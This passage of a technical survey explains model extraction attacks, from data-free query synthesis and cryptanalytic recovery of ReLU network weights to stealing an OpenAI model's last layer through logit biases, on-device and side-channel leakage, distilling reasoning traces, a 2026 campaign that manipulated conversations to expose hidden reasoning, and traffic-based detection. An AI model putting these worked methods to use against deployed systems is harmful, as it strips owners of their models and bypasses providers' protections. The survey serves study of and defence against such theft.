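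The estimate depends on detecting tiny changes in the victim's answers. Truong and colleagues change the picture by only 0.001, which almost never changes the label, so if the service returns only labels, the victim's part of the slope is nearly always zero. Kariyappa and colleagues acknowledge that hiding the probabilities would make their attack harder, though perhaps not impossible. Rounding the probabilities coarsely could have a similar effect, since it would also hide small changes.

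### Budgets and accuracies

| Attack | Victim's task | Queries | Victim | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAZE | Clothing | 30 million | 91.0% | 82.9% |
| MAZE | Traffic signs | 30 million | 97.4% | 88.3% |
| MAZE | House numbers | 30 million | 95.3% | 94.3% |
| MAZE | CIFAR-10 | 30 million | 92.3% | 89.9% |
| Data-Free Model Extraction | House numbers | 2 million | 96.2% | 95.2% |
| Data-Free Model Extraction | CIFAR-10 | 20 million | 95.5% | 88.1% |

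On CIFAR-10, both attacks use a small fraction of the 750 million queries in *ES Attack* and produce better copies, although the victim models differ. But the MAZE result is uncertain. Truong and colleagues, who report that the MAZE team declined to share its code, rebuilt the attack from its description and reached only 45.6% on CIFAR-10 with 20 million queries. On house numbers, the rebuilt attack reached 91.1% with 2 million queries. These attacks are sensitive to their settings, so an undocumented detail could explain the poor result on CIFAR-10.

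That sensitivity is a problem for any thief. Truong and colleagues note that their query budgets exclude the queries used to find good settings. A thief without real pictures also has no test set for comparing copies.

Kariyappa and colleagues report that MAZE clearly beats Jacobian-based augmentation, which reached 25.1% on CIFAR-10 and 12.8% on traffic signs in their tests. But they ran the older attack with 100 seeds and six rounds, or 6,400 inputs, while MAZE had 30 million queries. The result shows that the older attack makes inaccurate copies when it has few queries, but doesn't show that it would lose to MAZE with the same number.

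The thief needs far fewer queries with a few real examples. In a variant called MAZE-PD, the thief has 100 pictures from the victim's training set. Another network, the critic, learns to tell these from generated pictures, and the generator learns to make pictures that the critic scores as real and on which the victim and the copy disagree. Reaching 90% of the victim's accuracy took 1.25 million queries instead of 30 million for the traffic-sign copy, and 10 million instead of 30 million for the CIFAR-10 copy. The generated pictures also began to resemble signs and cars.

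Even so, a large set of related photographs works much better than synthetic queries. Truong and colleagues got a copy with 93.5% accuracy using 50,000 CIFAR-100 pictures, but only 88.1% using 20 million synthetic queries, 400 times as many. Other public data gave much less accurate copies, at 66.6% with pictures of house numbers and 37.2% with handwritten digits. Synthesis therefore makes most sense for a thief who can't get data similar to the victim's.

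### Three attacks on the same victims

Chen and colleagues tested Jacobian-based augmentation and the ES Attack on the same small victim models as the Knockoff attack. The table gives the copies' accuracy.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SpeechCommands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim model | 98.5% | 84.8% | 94.9% |
| Public data (Knockoff) | 94.8% | 74.4% | 86.6% |
| Jacobian-based augmentation | 83.6% | 40.3% | 40.1% |
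| ES Attack | 88.7% | 67.1% | failed |

Jacobian-based augmentation did worst of the three attacks on both image tasks, even though it was the only one seeded with genuine examples of the task, which came from the test data.

This is probably because all its queries descend from a few seeds. After six steps of 0.1, no pixel has changed by more than 0.6, and many have gone up and back down, or the reverse, so much of each seed's original pattern remains. If no seed shows a horse from behind, the later queries are unlikely to show one either. This matters less for digits, which vary little, than for photographs or recordings. The attack can also tolerate such gaps when used for its original purpose, because the copy only needs to resemble the victim near the inputs the attacker wants to alter.

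The ES Attack starts each picture from new noise and keeps varying the output it aims for, so it can explore much more of the input space. That probably explains its 27-point lead on CIFAR-10. Public photographs still gave a better copy, presumably because they contain the edges, textures and shapes that the victim learned to use.

The 67.1% is also well below the 84.6% reported in *ES Attack* itself. The victim in that paper was larger and more accurate, and the attack is so resource-intensive that a difference in the number of rounds could matter too.

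The failure on speech is harder to explain. The attack's original tests used only pictures. The speech victim's outputs on noise may vary too little for the copy to learn from them. Because the copy is a recurrent network, the gradients used to shape the queries must also pass back through every step of the recording, which can make them very small or unstable. Either problem could stop the attack at the start, when the copy is still random and its gradients can't yet guide the queries usefully.

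### Generators that someone else has trained

The generators in MAZE and Data-Free Model Extraction use so many queries because they learn from the victim's predictions. A thief can now start with a text-to-image model that has already learned what photographs look like, use it to generate thousands of pictures of deer or horses, and query the victim only to label them. This should also help with the rare classes that random public pictures often miss.

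Such pictures are still not as good as real ones. In *Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk et al., 2025), a SimpleNet copy made with computer-generated pictures had fidelity more than 20 points lower than one made with the victim's own training pictures. The thief also has to know what the classes mean in order to describe them, and the generator must have learned the subject. A general image generator can draw a horse, but it may not reproduce the small changes in a retina scan that separate one grade of eye disease from the next. But realistic pictures of the right subject should be harder to detect than noise, because they resemble what honest customers send.

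## Cases between full access and query access

Chen and colleagues consider a white-box thief, who knows every parameter of the victim model, and an extraction thief, who knows none. Many thieves would know only some. Some can work out parameters from the answers to their queries. Others start with part of the model because it is public, is stored on a device they own, or leaks from the hardware that runs it.

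### Solving for the parameters of a simple model

The easiest model to recover from queries is a logistic regression with two classes. With two features, it computes the score $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b$ and turns it into the probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\text{score}})$ of the first class. A thief who sees $p$ can recover the score, because it equals the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Each answer therefore gives a linear equation in the unknown parameters $w_1$, $w_2$ and $b$.

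| Query $(x_1, x_2)$ | Probability returned | Log-odds | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.269 | −1 | $b = -1$ |
| (1, 0) | 0.731 | 1 | $w_1 + b = 1$ |
| (0, 1) | 0.622 | 0.5 | $w_2 + b = 0.5$ |

The bias is −1 and the weights are 2 and 1.5. The thief now has the model itself and can calculate every other answer. At (1, 1), for example, the score is 2.5 and the probability is 0.924.

A model with $d$ features has $d + 1$ unknowns, so $d + 1$ suitable queries are enough to recover it, however much data the owner used for training. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues recovered two-class models this way in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, using 41 queries on average and never more than 113. At Google's prices at the time, the queries would have cost less than ten cents.

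The answers of a network with a hidden layer also give equations for its parameters, but no simple formula solves them. Tramèr and colleagues searched for a solution with gradient descent, which is the same calculation as training a copy on the victim's probabilities. For a network with 2,225 parameters, 11,125 queries produced a copy that agreed with the victim on 99.96% of test inputs. However, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues stress in *Extraction meets Distillation* (2026) that such agreement does not identify a network's parameters.

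### Finding where a neuron switches on

An attacker can recover the parameters of a network built from ReLU neurons almost exactly. A ReLU neuron outputs zero until its weighted input becomes positive. While no neuron switches on or off, the network is linear, so its output changes at a constant rate as its input moves along a straight line. The rate changes only at a critical point, where a neuron's input passes through zero. Jagielski and colleagues used critical points to extract networks with one hidden layer, and *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) extended the attack to deeper ones.

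Suppose one hidden neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ and the output layer multiplies the result by 3. The thief knows none of these numbers and proceeds as follows:

1. Choose a random line through the input space and measure the slope of the output at both ends, using pairs of queries that are very close together. If the slopes differ, a neuron switches somewhere between them. Keep halving the interval to locate the point, say (0.5, 0).
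2. Measure how much the slope changes at that point in each input direction. Along $x_1$ it jumps by 3 × 2 = 6, and along $x_2$ by 3 × 1 = 3. The other neurons contribute the same slope on both sides, so they cancel out.
3. Take the ratio of the jumps, 2 to 1, as the ratio of the neuron's incoming weights. The neuron's input is zero at (0.5, 0), so if the weights are 2 and 1, the bias must be −1.

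The thief learns the weights only up to a common factor. The factor's size doesn't matter, because the outgoing weights can make up for it, but its sign does. A neuron that switches on as $x_1$ rises and adds a slope of 6 causes the same jump in slope as one that switches off and removes a slope of −6. To tell them apart, the thief moves this neuron's input slightly up and then down while keeping the other neurons' inputs fixed. The output changes only on the side where the neuron is on.

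After recovering one layer, the thief can calculate its outputs and attack the next layer in the same way, but this gets harder with depth. At any given input, about half the neurons are off, which hides the weights attached to them, so the thief has to combine partial results from several critical points of the same neuron. Errors also grow. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov found that an error of about $10^{-6}$ in the first layer became $10^{-4}$ in the second, which could make the third impossible to recover without refining the estimates.

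Their largest network had 128 hidden neurons and 100,480 parameters. Extracting it took about 3 million queries and less than an hour, and the copy's output was never off by more than about 0.00000003. Their deepest network had three hidden layers but only 1,110 parameters.

These results assume that the thief knows the architecture, can send any list of numbers as input, and receives the raw output calculated with 64-bit precision. A real image service that accepts only 256 brightness levels and rounds its probabilities would make the tiny steps in this attack very difficult. The attack also requires an activation function with sharp bends. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) explains that the method does not work with smooth activation functions, such as the sigmoid, because they have no critical points.

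### Exact extraction up to 2026

For several years the attack stalled at about the third hidden layer. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Deep*, found two reasons. A single region of the input space often gave too few independent equations to determine a neuron's weights, and the attack could misidentify neurons in later layers as part of the layer under attack. After fixing both problems, they extracted networks with eight hidden layers, though each layer had only eight neurons.

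Other groups have attacked convolutional networks and services that return only labels. Without probabilities, the thief cannot measure slopes, but can use queries to trace the decision boundary, which bends wherever it crosses a critical point. In *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) used these bends to recover both convolutional layers of a LeNet-5, the kind of network used as the digit victim in the DeepJudge experiments. *Algebraic Attack on Convolutional Neural Networks with Max Pooling* (2026) had done this from raw outputs.

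| Attack | Answers used | What the thief recovered | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov | Raw output | One hidden layer of 128 neurons, 100,480 parameters | 3 million | Under 1 hour |
| *Navigating the Deep* | Raw outputs | Eight hidden layers of 8 neurons, about 25,000 parameters | 930 million | 19.5 hours |
| *Algebraic Attack* | Raw outputs | Two convolutional layers, about 2,600 parameters | 160 million | 42 hours |
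| Chen, Tang and colleagues | Labels only | The same two layers | 2.1 billion | 12.7 hours |

Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues recovered 99.9% of the weights that can affect the output of the eight-layer network, but about 98% of the network's weights are in the first layer, which is the easiest to recover. The few missing weights in later layers affected the output on about 27% of inputs. When the researchers doubled the width to 16 neurons, the attack stopped at the seventh layer.

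In September 2026, Ito, Miura and Todo published the first complete label-only extraction of trained networks with several hidden layers, in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*. The networks had four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons and were trained on pictures of digits or clothing. The copies gave the same label as the victim on more than 98% of 100,000 random-noise inputs, so the figure does not measure how well the copies classify real pictures.

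Knowing the architecture is also becoming less important. A neuron in a convolutional layer takes input from only a small patch of the image, so most of its recovered weights are zero. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, use the pattern of zeros to work out the filter size and how far the filter moves at each step. They correctly identified the architecture of every network they tested, with only a few extra queries.

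Cost remains a serious obstacle. The label-only attack on LeNet-5 would cost about $2 million to extract some 2,600 parameters, at the $1 per thousand queries that image services once charged. Training an approximate copy on the victim model's outputs is far cheaper and also works on networks with millions of parameters.

### The last layer of a production language model

Language models are much too large for these attacks, and many use smooth activation functions. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, consider full recovery impractical for models with billions of parameters. However, an attacker can recover one layer.

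A language model turns a prompt into a list of $h$ numbers, its hidden state. The last layer multiplies this list by a table of weights $W$, called the embedding projection matrix, to get one raw score (a logit) for each of the $l$ tokens in the vocabulary. The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden state. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, while $h$ is typically a few thousand.

This imbalance reveals the hidden size $h$. Suppose a model has four tokens and a hidden state of two numbers, $(a, b)$, and its logits are $(a,\; b,\; a+b,\; 2a-b)$. The hidden state (1, 2) gives the logits (1, 2, 3, 0), and (3, 1) gives (3, 1, 4, 5). The thief sees only the logits, but finds after a few more prompts that every new list is a linear combination of the first two, so the hidden size must be 2. For a real model, the thief collects slightly more than $h$ lists of logits and counts the independent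 directions with a singular value decomposition, which works despite small rounding errors.

The same calculation recovers $W$ only up to multiplication by an unknown $h \times h$ matrix, because the logits would be the same if the rest of the model used different coordinates for the hidden state and $W$ compensated for the change.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, carried out this attack on OpenAI's models. The API did not return all the logits. It returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens, and it let customers add a bias to the logits of up to 300 tokens. The thief can combine these two features. Adding a large bias to four tokens pushes them into the top five, next to the token that was already the most likely. If the API then returns $y_i$ for a boosted token and $y_R$ for the reference token, the original logits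 $z$ satisfy

$$z_i - z_R = y_i - y_R - B$$

where $B$ is the bias. For example, with a bias of 30 and log-probabilities of −1.4 and −25.4, the boosted token's logit was originally 6 below the reference token's. Repeating this for other groups of four tokens reveals the whole list.

| OpenAI model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of recovering the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
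| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI, which had approved the experiment in advance, confirmed that all five sizes were correct. The team did not extract the last layer of the three newer models, and it deleted the data afterwards. OpenAI and Google, whose PaLM-2 was also vulnerable, then changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. Removing only one of the two features may not be enough, because Carlini and colleagues showed that a thief who can set biases but sees no probabilities can still find the logits by trial and error, at about ten times the cost.

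The thief does not get a working model from this, because the last layer can't answer a prompt by itself. The hidden size does hint at how large the model is, which companies often keep secret. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to the layer below. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) finds that the logits can sometimes reveal a bottleneck in that layer, but this is still far from recovering the layer's weights. As a defence, *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) proposes altering the logits slightly so that the thief can no longer count the independent directions.

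### A victim built on a public model

Many companies build a classifier by finetuning a public network such as a ResNet. A thief who knows which network a company used already has the architecture and a good approximation of most of the parameters.

If the owner trained only a new last layer and left the rest of the public network unchanged, a thief can steal the model by solving equations. The thief runs each picture through the public network to get its features, and the victim's probabilities then give linear equations in the last layer's weights. A ResNet-18 has 512 features, so 513 suitable queries would be enough in principle if the service returns precise probabilities for all classes. Carlini and colleagues note that earlier researchers extracted the private last layer of a language model whose encoder was public in much the same way. If the owner finetuned every layer, the equations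 no longer hold exactly, but the public network is still a good starting point for training a copy.

The thief may first have to find out which public network the owner used. Shukla, Alam and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing the Invisible*, did this with pictures altered to cause errors. Different architectures tend to make different mistakes on the same altered picture, so the thief can finetune many public networks in advance, record their mistakes and compare them with the victim's. Shukla and colleagues also timed the victim's answers to narrow down the candidates. They picked the right architecture out of 27 in 88.8% of cases, with fewer than 20 queries. Their thief had data similar to the victim's training data and saw the top five probabilities. The method identifies the architecture, which points to the public model, but does not reveal what the owner changed in finetuning.

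### Models on devices and physical leakage

A thief who has the device a model runs on may be able to copy the whole model file, which gives them the same access as a thief who finetunes or prunes a copied model. *SoK: All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction* (Nayan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reviews attempts to do this with phone apps. One project unpacked 16,500 Android apps and found 211 deep-learning models. A later project examined three app stores and found that 34% to 76% of the models, depending on the store, had no protection.

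Encrypting the file does not protect the parameters in the device's memory while the app is running. A stronger defence is to run the model in a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that other programs cannot read. The thief then has only black-box access, but if the model works offline, the owner has no log of the queries and cannot limit or charge for them, as it could with an online API. An attack that needs hundreds of millions of queries is then limited mainly by how fast the device can answer.

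Hardware can also leak information while it computes. A chip's power consumption and electromagnetic emissions depend on the operations it performs and the numbers it handles. *A Review of Confidentiality Threats Against Embedded Neural Network Models* (Joud, Moëllic and colleagues, 2021) describes how an attacker with a probe near the chip can infer a network's architecture, and sometimes its parameters, from these signals. Hardware in data centres can leak too. Carlini and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker running programs on the same server as the victim model recovered the sizes of all its hidden layers.

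Knowing the architecture is most useful for exact extraction, since most of those attacks assume the attacker knows it. Joud and colleagues expect that combining physical measurements with queries would make extraction easier than using either alone.

### Attacks in sequence

Once a thief has extracted a copy, they know its architecture and all its parameters, so they can do anything to it that requires white-box access. Tramèr and colleagues showed how useful this can be with a network that recognised the faces of 40 people. An earlier attack could reconstruct a recognisable face by querying the network directly, but would have needed about 800,000 queries for all 40. Tramèr and colleagues used 41,216 queries to extract a copy, and the faces they reconstructed from it looked the same as those from the direct attack.

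A thief can prune or finetune an extracted model just as they would a copied one. They can also steal the model file first and then train a new network on the stolen model's outputs. These sequences fall under different parts of the two threat models.

| | Steal the file, then prune or finetune it | Extract a copy, then prune or finetune it | Steal the file, then train a new network on its answers |
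|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters inherited from the victim | Most of them | None, unless the extraction was exact | None |
| Queries the owner can log | None | All those used for extraction | None |
| Limit on queries | Does not apply | Price and risk of detection | Only the thief's own computing power |
| Data needed | A small dataset for the task | Auxiliary samples, then a small dataset for the task | Auxiliary samples |

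In the middle column, the assumptions of the extraction threat model hold until the thief has the copy. After that, the thief works offline and knows all of the copy's parameters but still none of the victim's. Comparing the two networks' weights would therefore normally show no relationship, even before any pruning. Any resemblance could come from a public model that both networks started from.

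The assumption that the thief has a small dataset for the task is the most likely to fail. A thief without one can still finetune on the transfer set, but the victim supplied that set's labels, so the training would tend to pull the copy back towards the victim's behaviour. Finetuning on correctly labelled examples could fix some of the mistakes the copy shares with the victim, which would improve the copy and make it harder to recognise.

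The second step can also lower accuracy, which is a problem for an extracted copy that is already less accurate than its victim. If pruning 60% of the weights and finetuning the rest reduced the accuracy of Chen and colleagues' Knockoff copy of the CIFAR-10 victim by as much as it reduced the stolen file's, the copy's accuracy would fall from 74.4% to about 71%. The actual loss could be larger or smaller, since the two networks have different weights.

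A thief has the most freedom when they copy the model first and then train a new network on the copy's outputs. The owner can't limit or log the queries, and the new network can have any architecture. But this takes more computation than pruning or finetuning the copy. An owner who later suspects theft would have to look for evidence in the new network's behaviour, including any watermark that survived the training.

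## Extraction from language models that return text

Most customers of a language model get only text back. To write its answer, the victim model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The thief sees the drawn tokens but not their probabilities.

An image classifier has one task and a fixed list of classes, but a language model accepts any request, so no set of queries can cover everything it does. A thief therefore normally targets particular skills, such as mathematics or programming. The copy usually starts from a capable open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters are public. Such a model can already write and solve problems, so the thief's gain is how much it improves after training on the victim's answers.

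Fidelity is harder to define here because the victim model can return different text for the same question. Researchers mostly test how many problems the copy solves.

### Training on sampled text

Let $x$ be a prompt and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ the tokens of the victim's answer. The thief trains the copy to make those tokens probable:

$$L = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{(x,y)}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log q(y_t \mid x,\, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

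Here $q$ is the copy's probability for the next token, given the prompt and the answer so far, and $M$ is the total number of answer tokens in the transfer set. Minimizing this loss is ordinary finetuning on text that another model wrote. Developers who distil their own language models often use the same loss.

We can compare this with training on full probabilities by treating the vectors from the earlier photograph example as next-word probabilities. The victim assigns 0.70 to "cat", 0.25 to "dog" and 0.05 to "fox", while the copy assigns them 0.60, 0.15 and 0.25.

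| What the thief sees | How often | Gradient for cat, dog, fox |
|---|---|---|
| The full vector | Always | (−0.10, −0.10, 0.20) |
| The token "cat" | 70% | (−0.40, 0.15, 0.25) |
| The token "dog" | 25% | (0.60, −0.85, 0.25) |
| The token "fox" | 5% | (0.60, 0.15, −0.75) |

Weighted by how often they occur, the last three rows average exactly (−0.10, −0.10, 0.20). Training on sampled text therefore pushes the copy in the right direction on average, unlike training on the output of a classifier that always returns its top label. But any single step can be far off. To estimate the 5% for "fox" with a standard error of one percentage point, the thief would need about 475 draws from the same position in the same text. Answers to the same prompt soon diverge, so the thief rarely gets more than a few such draws, and the copy has to learn from similar positions in other texts instead. Many services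 also let customers lower the sampling temperature, which makes the most likely tokens come up more often. A copy trained on that text learns the sharpened probabilities rather than the original ones.

For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a full probability vector contains 99,999 independent numbers, while one sampled token conveys at most 16.6 bits. The length of the answers partly makes up for this, because an answer of 1,000 tokens gives the thief 1,000 training targets for one query, whereas a label-only image classifier gives one.

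### Queries of random words

The first successful attacks on large pretrained language models targeted ones with much simpler outputs. Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, finetuned BERT for four tasks and copied the resulting models. The thief had no training data for the tasks but could start from the same public BERT model.

The team tried two kinds of query, strings of random words and real sentences and paragraphs from Wikipedia. Some tasks need two related texts, so the team added simple rules. For questions about a passage, for example, they drew random words from the passage, put a word such as "what" in front and added a question mark at the end. These questions were nonsense even when the passage was real.

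| Task | Queries | Estimated cost | Victim | Copy, random words | Copy, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a sentence positive or negative? | 67,349 | $62 | 93.1% | 90.1% | 91.4% |
| Does one sentence follow from another, contradict it, or neither? | 392,702 | $388 | 85.8% | 76.3% | 77.8% |
| Find the answer to a question in a passage | 87,599 | $115 | 90.6 | 79.1 | 86.1 |
| Answer yes or no from a passage | 9,427 | $5 | 76.1% | Failed | 66.8% |
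| The same task with 50 times the queries | 471,350 | $516 | 76.1% | Not tested | 72.7% |

The third row gives F1 scores, which measure the word overlap between the copy's answer and the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 100. The yes-or-no results are weaker than they look, because always giving the more common answer would score 62.1%.

Hiding the probabilities hardly protected these victim models. The copies in the first two rows scored 91.3% and 77.1% when trained on Wikipedia queries and labels alone. These tasks have only two or three classes, whereas Atli and colleagues' copy of a bird classifier, which lost 37 points when it received only labels, had 200.

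The copies must have gotten most of their knowledge of English from pretraining. Krishna and colleagues trained a small network without a pretrained language model on the passage questions. It scored 79.5 when it learned from the victim's answers to real questions, but only 58.9 with the Wikipedia queries. A copy that started from XLNet, a stronger public model than BERT, scored 89.2 with the same queries. People could make little sense of the nonsense questions. Even on those that five separately trained victims had answered identically, human readers picked the same answer only 23% of the time.

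Nonsense queries are easy to detect. A classifier that the team trained to recognise the Wikipedia queries was about 99% accurate, although a thief with real questions would have evaded it. Nonsense queries would probably also work poorly against a chatbot, which can reply that the question makes no sense. The thief needs prompts that make the victim model use the skill the thief wants to copy.

### Why written reasoning is valuable

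Recent language models write out intermediate steps before they answer hard problems. This text is called a reasoning trace or chain of thought. If a thief asks for 17 × 24, the answer "408" provides at most a few tokens to train on, and the copy would have to learn to produce them without intermediate steps. A trace such as "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, 340 + 68 = 408" contains more tokens, each easy to predict from the ones before, and the same procedure works for 23 × 35. For a long proof or a programming task, the trace can also include failed attempts and checks that never appear in the final answer.

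The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, counts the extraction of reasoning among the most urgent threats in its briefing *Adversarial Distillation* (2026). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI hide their models' full reasoning traces and show customers summaries instead. Whether this protects the models depends on how much a copy can learn from the summaries.

How well a defense works also depends on what the thief does next. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier studies tested the copy straight after it had learned from the victim's text. A serious competitor would go on to reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

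Reinforcement learning can reward a correct attempt only if the model makes one. If a copy solves a problem on 1% of its tries, the chance of at least one success in 16 tries is 15%. If training on the victim's text raises the 1% to 10%, that chance rises to 81%, so the copy has a correct attempt to learn from in most rounds. In Javaheri and colleagues' experiments with mathematics problems, reinforcement learning alone beat training on another model's answers in almost every case, and doing both in sequence gave the best results.

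### What a copy can learn from a summary

To compare summaries with full traces, the same team chose a victim whose traces they could read, a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. A second model summarised each trace in plain language, keeping the key results but not the full derivations. A weak third model, with 3 billion parameters, then expanded the summaries and final answers into approximate traces, which had to be useful for training but did not have to match the originals. The copy was a 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

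The copy trained on expanded summaries was at first worse than the copy trained on full traces. After reinforcement learning, the two were essentially equal, and both did better than a model trained by reinforcement learning alone. The team then repeated the attack on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini, whose full traces they had obtained through a flaw they reported to the companies. The expanded summaries again worked about as well as the full traces.

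The comparison leaves out GSM8K, the easiest of the three mathematics tests, on which the copies made from summaries sometimes forgot more than the other copies. The copies were also very small, and every task was a mathematics problem whose answer a program could check.

*Combatting adversarial distillation*, which OpenAI published on 20 November 2026, reports an experiment that points the other way. One copy of a model trained on summaries of an advanced OpenAI model's work on programming and defensive cybersecurity, and a second copy trained on the full traces. Both then had a light round of reinforcement learning. The figures below come from a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), and are for copies allowed about 520,000 tokens per task, the largest allowance tested.

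| Test of cyber ability | Stage | Trained on summaries | Trained on full traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench | After | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | After | 30.6% | 38.4% |

After reinforcement learning, the gap on SEC-bench Pro shrank from 11.8 to 7.8 points, while the gap on ExploitBench grew from 6.4 to 9.8. Both should have closed if reinforcement learning had made the source of the text irrelevant. With an allowance of about 16,000 tokens, however, the copy trained on summaries scored higher on ExploitBench, 18.0% against 13.6%.

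Several differences could explain the disagreement with Javaheri and colleagues. Long cybersecurity tasks may depend on details that a summary omits, and more reinforcement learning might have narrowed the gaps further. The report also doesn't mention expanding the summaries before training. Hiding full traces probably slows a thief down on long tasks. But the report gives no figures for a copy trained without any of the victim's text, so we can't tell how much the summaries helped.

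### The accusations of 2026

Companies with less computing power have a strong motive to use a competitor's answers. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

On 8 September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of copying American models. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say these companies took billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok over millions of exchanges, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They describe the practice as the core of the companies' development strategy. The companies allegedly spread their requests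 over many accounts, cloud providers and resellers to avoid detection and get around restrictions on customers in China.

The advisory lists models that DeepSeek allegedly used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but some of the dates don't fit. R1 came out in January 2025, yet the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out that August and September. DeepSeek released updated versions of R1 and V3 during 2025, which might explain some of the entries, but GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 came out after the period the agencies give.

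On 30 September, in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, OpenAI accused a group of users of trying to extract its models' hidden reasoning. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI noticed the first activity on 1 July and counted 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI says it stopped the campaign.

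The operators manipulated conversations so that the model wrote out reasoning that was supposed to stay hidden. They did not break OpenAI's encryption or enter its databases. The number of the 16,000 prompts that succeeded is not public. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot AI but, as Johnson notes, gave no technical evidence and declined to share more for security reasons.

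In its earlier accusation against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, details of the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms. It attributes just over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, including some in which Claude graded answers against a scoring guide.

When a competitor uses the victim model as a grader in this way, the competitor's model writes its own answers, and the victim's scores determine which of them reinforcement learning rewards, so the competitor is not building a transfer set. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, also lists cleaning training data as a use of the victim model. Both uses transfer some of the victim's ability, but the new model may never be trained on a sentence that the victim wrote, so it is a copy only in a loose sense.

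### How much the copying mattered

Some people doubt that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy. DeepSeek's researchers disputed similar allegations in 2025, as Javaheri and colleagues note, though the allegations resurfaced in 2026. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that the benefits are uneven because a developer without a full training pipeline for some skill can improve greatly by training on a leading model's answers, but most distillation only uses the model to process and refine existing data. CNAS replies in effect that capable companies in a highly competitive market would be unlikely to invest so much in distillation if it did not benefit them.

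The volumes are large but easy to overstate. CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, that the 16 million exchanges Anthropic reported contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. It compares this with the 6.4 billion tokens of example answers that DeepSeek is thought to have used to finetune R1, and says even a third of the total would be larger "by orders of magnitude". A third would be 8 to 21 times as large, or about one order of magnitude. DeepSeek accounted for only 150,000 of the exchanges. If these were of average length, they contained 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens, fewer than the R1 set. But Anthropic could count only the exchanges it detected on its own service, so DeepSeek may have collected much more elsewhere.

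Developers tend to describe the stolen text as a starting point. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) writes that such data mostly prepares a model for reinforcement learning, which produces the big gains in ability. Beren works at Zyphra, an AI company that also trains on other models' outputs. In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert, writing as natolambert, expects developers to benefit most from this data when they enter a field where American models are far ahead. He also doubts the agencies' claim that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, because he thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have had much effect.

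These descriptions can be accurate even if the copied text had a large effect. In Javaheri and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning contributed more than the victim's text when each was used alone, but it achieved more in models that had first trained on that text. A developer can therefore truthfully say that most of the improvement came during reinforcement learning, even if that stage would have achieved less without the copied answers.

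Measuring the effect directly would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the American data. CNAS notes that outsiders have neither the model's training data nor the copied answers, and that the experiment would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models is also inconclusive. Chinese models do relatively well on programming and science tests, which could be because they learned from American answers or because their developers concentrated on useful skills.

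### Looking for a thief in the traffic

A request to solve a programming problem looks the same whether it comes from someone stealing the model or an honest customer, so monitoring has to consider many requests together. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) compares batches of 1,500 incoming queries with past queries from honest customers.

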